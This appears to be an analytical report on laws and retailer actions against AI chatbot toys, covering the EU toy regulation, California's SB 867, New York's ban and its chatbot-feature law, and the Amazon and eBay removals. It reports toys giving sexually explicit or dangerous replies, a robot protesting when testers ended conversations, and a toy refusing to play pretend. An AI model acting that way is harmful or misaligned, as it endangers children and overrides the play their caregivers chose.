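The owl's AI model could be replaced a month after the owl passes every check. Under the Toy Safety Regulation, a toy must stay safe for as long as people can be expected to use it, so its maker remains responsible after the sale. If a notified body has certified the owl, the maker must also tell that body about any change that might affect the owl's safety and get its approval.

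Someone other than the original maker can become legally responsible for a toy by making a "substantial modification" to it, including through software. The change must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and the original maker must not have foreseen or planned it. This rule is easy to apply to a shop that installs new software in old toys and resells them. It is less clear how it applies to a model provider that updates its model for thousands of customers, because the provider doesn't sell the toy and may not know that one of its customers makes one.

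A maker that expects model updates can't easily call them unforeseen, so it should be responsible for them. The same applies to a maker that lets parents choose between models, as FoloToy did with Kumma. Parents who alter a toy do not become manufacturers under the regulation.

The maker can reduce the risk by fixing the model version in its contract with the provider and testing each replacement before children hear it. But providers eventually withdraw old versions, and a small company may have only weeks to test a new one. If the company closes, the toy's product passport must remain available until ten years after the toy went on sale, but there may be nobody left to check what the toy says to children.

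## The sales bans in California and New York and the removals by retailers

In the European Union, the maker of the plush owl has to show that it is safe. California and New York will ban many toys like it for several years, no matter how carefully their makers have tested them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 867 (SB 867) on 10 September 2026, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law on 24 November.

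California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 22 February, so neither is in force this Christmas. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) reports that, for now, Hochul has advised parents to find out how a toy uses AI, what data it collects and whether it can hold open-ended conversations. Amazon and eBay have already taken AI toys off sale.

### What the laws prohibit

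The California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, keeping one in order to sell it, and offering one to a retailer. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

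The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans "chatbot toys", meaning children's toys with an "AI companion" embedded in them or integrated with them. It borrows its definition of a children's toy from a federal statute, which covers products intended for play by children of 12 or under. The definition of an AI companion comes from an earlier state law, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025). Such a system simulates a lasting human-like relationship by doing three things:

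- It keeps information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones and keep the user engaged.
- It asks emotional questions that the user did not prompt.
- It sustains a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The word "and" joins these conditions, so a toy that meets only two of them probably falls outside the ban. California's definition is broader because it depends mainly on what the chatbot can do.

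| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Children's ages | Under 16 | 12 and under |
| In force | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | 22 February 2027 to 22 February 2032 |
| Systems exempt from the definition | Business and customer service bots, limited video game bots, some smart speakers | Customer service, internal business tools, research or technical assistance |
| Who can go to court | People harmed by a violation | The attorney general |
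| What a court can order | Damages or an end to the violation | Up to $15,000 a day per violation, or an end to the violation |

Neither ban depends on whether a toy talks about sex, matches or knives, although toys' replies about these subjects were a major reason for the laws. California's definition mentions sexually explicit conduct only in its exemption for video game bots. A toy bear could talk as explicitly as Kumma did and still fall outside New York's toy ban if it remembered nothing and never asked about a child's feelings, though another New York law would forbid the explicit talk.

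California leaves enforcement largely to families. SB 867 names no enforcement agency and sets no fine, but makes violations subject to the same civil liability as the state's existing law on companion chatbots. Parents may have little basis to sue if an illegal toy did not harm their child.

New York's attorney general doesn't have to prove that a toy injured anyone. A maker would have to sell about 150 Kumma bears a day, at $99 each, to take in as much as one maximum penalty. But the attorney general can sue only an "operator", someone who operates or provides an AI companion in a toy. This clearly describes the maker, but the law elsewhere lists sellers and distributors separately from operators. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the law applies to online and physical shops. The ban covers selling, but a shop could argue that the attorney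 general has no power to penalise it. An online marketplace could also argue that it only hosts other companies' sales.

Families may keep the AI toys they already own, unlike the German families who owned a Cayla doll when the regulator banned it. Neither law requires makers to switch off toys they have already sold. Reselling a toy could be illegal, however, because neither law exempts second-hand sales between private individuals.

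### Four products under the two laws

No court has interpreted either ban yet, so this table gives the most likely readings.

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Plush toy that remembers the child | Banned | Banned if it also asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a personal dialogue |
| Ordinary smart speaker | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chatbot app on a tablet | Outside the toy ban | Outside the toy ban |
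| Robot pet labelled for adults | Banned if the maker designs or markets it for children under 16 | Banned if it is really intended for children of 12 or under and meets all three conditions |

If the toy owl learned that a four-year-old's father was in hospital and asked the next morning, "Are you still worried about Daddy?", it would fall under both bans. To comply with New York's, the maker might instruct the model never to bring up feelings unless the child does. New York's definition concerns how a system is designed, so the owl might still be legal if the model occasionally broke that instruction. If it did so often, the attorney general could cite this as evidence that the instruction was not a serious attempt to comply.

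The same change would help less in California, because the owl could still keep a child company. An owl that forgot everything after each conversation would have a better chance of falling outside the ban. Its maker could argue that it can't sustain a relationship, but the words "including by" leave it unclear whether a chatbot must have that ability or whether the ability is only one example of how a chatbot can meet social needs.

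A smart speaker isn't normally a toy, because people don't buy it to play with. California also excludes stand-alone speakers from its definition of a companion chatbot, provided they don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to cause an emotional response. A panda-shaped speaker sold for children's play could lose that exclusion, since a good bedtime story is likely to cause an emotional response. New York has no such exclusion. *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), from Senator Andrew Gounardes's office, includes voice-activated devices among chatbot toys, but the law covers one only if it is also a children's toy.

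An app is not a physical product, so California's ban doesn't apply to it, and New York's is unlikely to. The bans would probably cover a toy tablet with a companion chatbot built in, and they might cover an ordinary stuffed rabbit that "talks" through an app on a parent's phone. New York's phrase "integrated with" could cover the rabbit, but a Californian court would have to decide whether the rabbit "includes" a chatbot on another device.

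OPB reports that Loona, a robot pet, uses OpenAI's technology. Printing "18+" on the box of a similar pet would not necessarily exempt it from the bans. In California, marketing the pet for children's play is enough to bring it under the ban, so an advertisement showing a six-year-old with it could count. New York's borrowed definition considers the maker's stated age only if it is reasonable, along with the advertising and how consumers commonly see the product. Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*, says many listings for AI toys already had contradictory ages, with "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18. A pet that is really sold as company for older people should stay legal in both states, even if a grandchild plays with it.

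### The earlier Californian law and the veto

SB 867 builds on SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) says SB 243 requires companies to have procedures that prevent companion chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm or sexually explicit material with users. SB 243 also lets people harmed by violations sue, and SB 867 extends that right to toys.

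If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI. It must also give them a reminder every three hours and encourage them to take a break. A preschooler could talk for two hours, as in the conversation about Thomas the Tank Engine, without getting a reminder.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. The bill covered apps as well as toys. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational AI, and promised to work with legislators in 2026 to build on SB 243. His concern was reasonable, because a language model's replies vary and few companies could rule out every foreseeable failure.

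SB 867 is stricter than AB 1064 but narrower. A maker can't avoid it by proving that its toy is safe, but a company can still offer the same chatbot to the same child in an app, subject to SB 243. Newsom's two decisions are consistent if he thinks children lose little by going without AI toys but could lose something useful without chatbots in general. To a four-year-old, though, a talking bear and a talking phone differ mainly in how they look and feel.

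### New York's law on chatbot features

New York has partly closed this gap. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hochul signed a law requiring companies to block "harmful features", including pretending to be a friend, for users under 18. According to the bill text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers generative AI that holds continuing conversations, whether in a toy or an app. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

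The listed features closely match the complaints about AI toys. When talking to minors, a chatbot may not suggest that it is alive or has human emotions, claim a personal relationship, flatter the user, encourage secrecy, produce sexually explicit content or use personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session. A toy owl redesigned to avoid New York's toy ban would therefore still violate the law if a child told it that their father was in hospital and it brought this up the next morning.

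Some of these rules would also limit harmless play. A chatbot that pretended to be Thomas would be suggesting that it was a character with feelings, so a toy could refuse to pretend, as Gabbo did when it spoiled children's games. The bill doesn't define flattery, so a cautious maker might be unsure whether its toy could praise a child's drawing.

Before offering these features, a company must use a permitted method to check that the user is not a minor. A parent would pass the check, and a child who later borrowed the phone would get the adult version unless the company realised that a child was using it. The bill is therefore likely to protect children better if they have their own account or toy than if they use a parent's phone.

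Business groups opposed the bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the Business Council of New York State, which said the bill defined chatbots too broadly and would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. This objection is more serious for a sixteen-year-old doing homework than for a three-year-old.

### Bills in Congress and other states

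California and New York are still exceptions. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to ban chatbots in children's toys nationwide, but it has not become law. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a Maryland bill to regulate the toys died. A Pennsylvania House bill would impose a three-year moratorium, according to Giella.

Families elsewhere in the United States can still buy AI toys legally, and a New Yorker could probably buy one in a neighbouring state. A retailer that stops selling a toy nationwide can therefore affect more families than a law in one state.

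### What the retailers did

NBC News bought the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised for children as young as three, from Amazon and got it to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail. Tangermann (2026) reported on 17 November, in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, that Walmart, Target and Macy's had agreed to pull the cat after NBC contacted them. Amazon had not responded and was still selling it. Within days, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's also pulled the toys PIRG had criticised.

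On 23 November more than 155 groups and experts wrote to the chief executives of Amazon and eBay. The signatories included Fairplay, the early-childhood organisation Zero to Three, Dana Suskind and Jenny Radesky. They said they had recently found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon in the United States, and nearly 30 on its British site in late October. As Verghese reports, they asked the companies to:

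- suspend sales of toys with generative chatbots that are marketed to under-16s or likely to be used by them;
- keep them off sale until independent tests show they are safe, including for children's development, mental health and privacy;
- stop listings that present chatbots to children as friends, and correct contradictory age labels;
- warn customers who have already bought the toys, and offer refunds.

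Most of the toys came from little-known third-party sellers, which makes it hard to remove them one at a time. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), summarising the Guardian, describes a plush bunny that Amazon removed after a British group tested it. The group said another seller was offering the bunny on Amazon within 48 hours. Amazon then removed that listing too.

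Amazon now requires approval before a brand can sell AI toys, so it no longer has to wait for a complaint about each toy. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 December that sellers must also meet new safety and privacy rules. According to Fairplay, the toys removed included some from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks" and that it was unclear how Amazon would decide which brands to approve. AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale, so a seller could try relabelling a children's robot as one for adults.

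Amazon's removals cover only the United States and Canada, but eBay announced a worldwide ban on 4 December (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*). eBay's new policy covers "toys designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot" (Faisal, 2026, *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*). The word "advertised" should help with toys that have contradictory age labels. But eBay will have to enforce the policy against many small sellers, some of whom may leave "AI" out of their listings.

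Walmart has not announced a ban on the whole category, but it told Giella that it blocks AI-powered and internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements, and that it may suspend or expel sellers who break its rules. A maker that builds a safer toy could benefit from this policy, provided the certification tests what the toy says. Walmart agreed to pull the Contixo cat from its online store, which suggests that its checks had not caught that toy.

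Retailers can act faster than legislators and can reverse their decisions without a vote. Their decisions affect families during the Christmas season, when many people buy toys.

### The case for a pause

Supporters of the bans want time to write safety standards before AI toys become common. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, compares the toys with other products that parents expect consumer law to have made safe. According to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, the pause will let lawmakers modernise the rules first. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1. New York's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, also wants experts to study the toys during the ban. His office quotes a conversation in which a Miko robot suggested a tree, roof or window to a tester who liked jumping from high places.

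The signatories of the letter to Amazon and eBay want makers to show that a toy is safe before children use it, rather than leaving testers to find faults and shops to withdraw the toy afterwards. They also point out that a company can change a toy's AI remotely, so a toy that passes a test today may behave differently tomorrow. This is a sound objection to relying on a single test, and it will still apply in 2031, so any permanent standard will need a rule for retesting toys after their models change.

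It is uncertain whether anyone will use the time during the bans to study the risks and write standards. California's SB 867 doesn't order a study, fund research or set a deadline for writing standards. Gounardes's office says a task force of several state agencies will study the risks while New York's ban is in force, but the law's text doesn't create one. When the bans expire, legislators could have to make the same decision with little more evidence than they had in 2026.

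### The case against it

In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Sameer Hinduja (2026) made this objection in August, before SB 867 passed. Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, says researchers know very little about AI toys. An afternoon in a laboratory can show how a child reacts to a toy, but not how a year of ordinary use affects the child. If families can't buy the toys, he argues, researchers will lose the chance to find out.

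Keeping the toys on sale has not produced much evidence either. The Cambridge researchers found few earlier studies and had to organise their own play sessions. Researchers can still study families in other states and countries, or families who bought a toy before the bans. But the bans make research harder than necessary. Both prohibit making the toys as well as selling them, and neither exempts scientific trials. A university in New York that built a robot like ELLA, gave it a memory, had it ask emotional questions and lent it to local families might be distributing an illegal chatbot toy. New York's exemption for "research or technical assistance" seems meant for software that helps adults with research, not for a robot that tells stories to children.

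Hinduja also argues that public testing works, because FoloToy fixed Kumma after PIRG exposed its explicit replies. He takes this as a sign that makers would also respond to enforceable rules.

Supporters can answer that Kumma's improvement did not make other toys safe. A year later PIRG found similar faults in two more, including Alilo's bunny, which it had already criticised. Franz said retailers had been pulling toys "one by one when they are called out", and that this was not enough. Outside testers also find faults only after a toy has gone on sale, and a charity can't test every new plush animal that appears online. The Kumma case is better evidence for compulsory testing before sale than for leaving the market alone.

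Hinduja objects that bans treat careful and careless companies alike, and this objection is harder to answer. He imagines one toy that lets parents read all transcripts, deletes them after 90 days and has working controls, and another with none of these features. SB 867 bans both, so it gives companies no reason to improve toys for sale in California before 2031. Amazon's removals likewise failed to reward Miko, whose robot had become less likely to protest when testers ended a conversation. Approving brands individually could restore the incentive to improve if Amazon published its requirements.

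He also points out that SB 867 doesn't cover apps, although children use them more. His figures come from a national US survey of teenagers, in which three in five had used a conversational chatbot and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. The figures are weak evidence about preschoolers, who usually need an adult to hand them a phone. However, if parents who can't buy a talking bear let their children use ChatGPT instead, the ban could leave some children with a product that wasn't meant for them. No one has measured how often this would happen.

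Miko is more conciliatory than Hinduja. It told Giella that it shares New York's commitment to protecting children, supports clear standards and is working to comply with state laws. It describes its robot as educational, but also markets it as a companion that helps children express their feelings, which is close to what both states have banned. Parents can turn off the robot's chatbot, but a robot sold with the chatbot would probably still "include" it, so Miko's safest course in California would be to sell a version without one.

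The disagreement is also about what makes the toys dangerous. Hinduja says children have long loved stuffed animals and told them secrets, and that the new problem is what the toys say, which standards can regulate. Both bans, however, define the forbidden toys mainly by the relationship they offer. Explicit and dangerous replies are well documented, but there is still no evidence that attachment to an AI toy causes lasting harm. This lack of evidence is a reason for caution with three-year-olds, since studies have yet to show that they benefit from having such a toy as a friend. It is also a reason to amend both laws before the bans expire to allow supervised trials with parents' consent and an independent ethics review.
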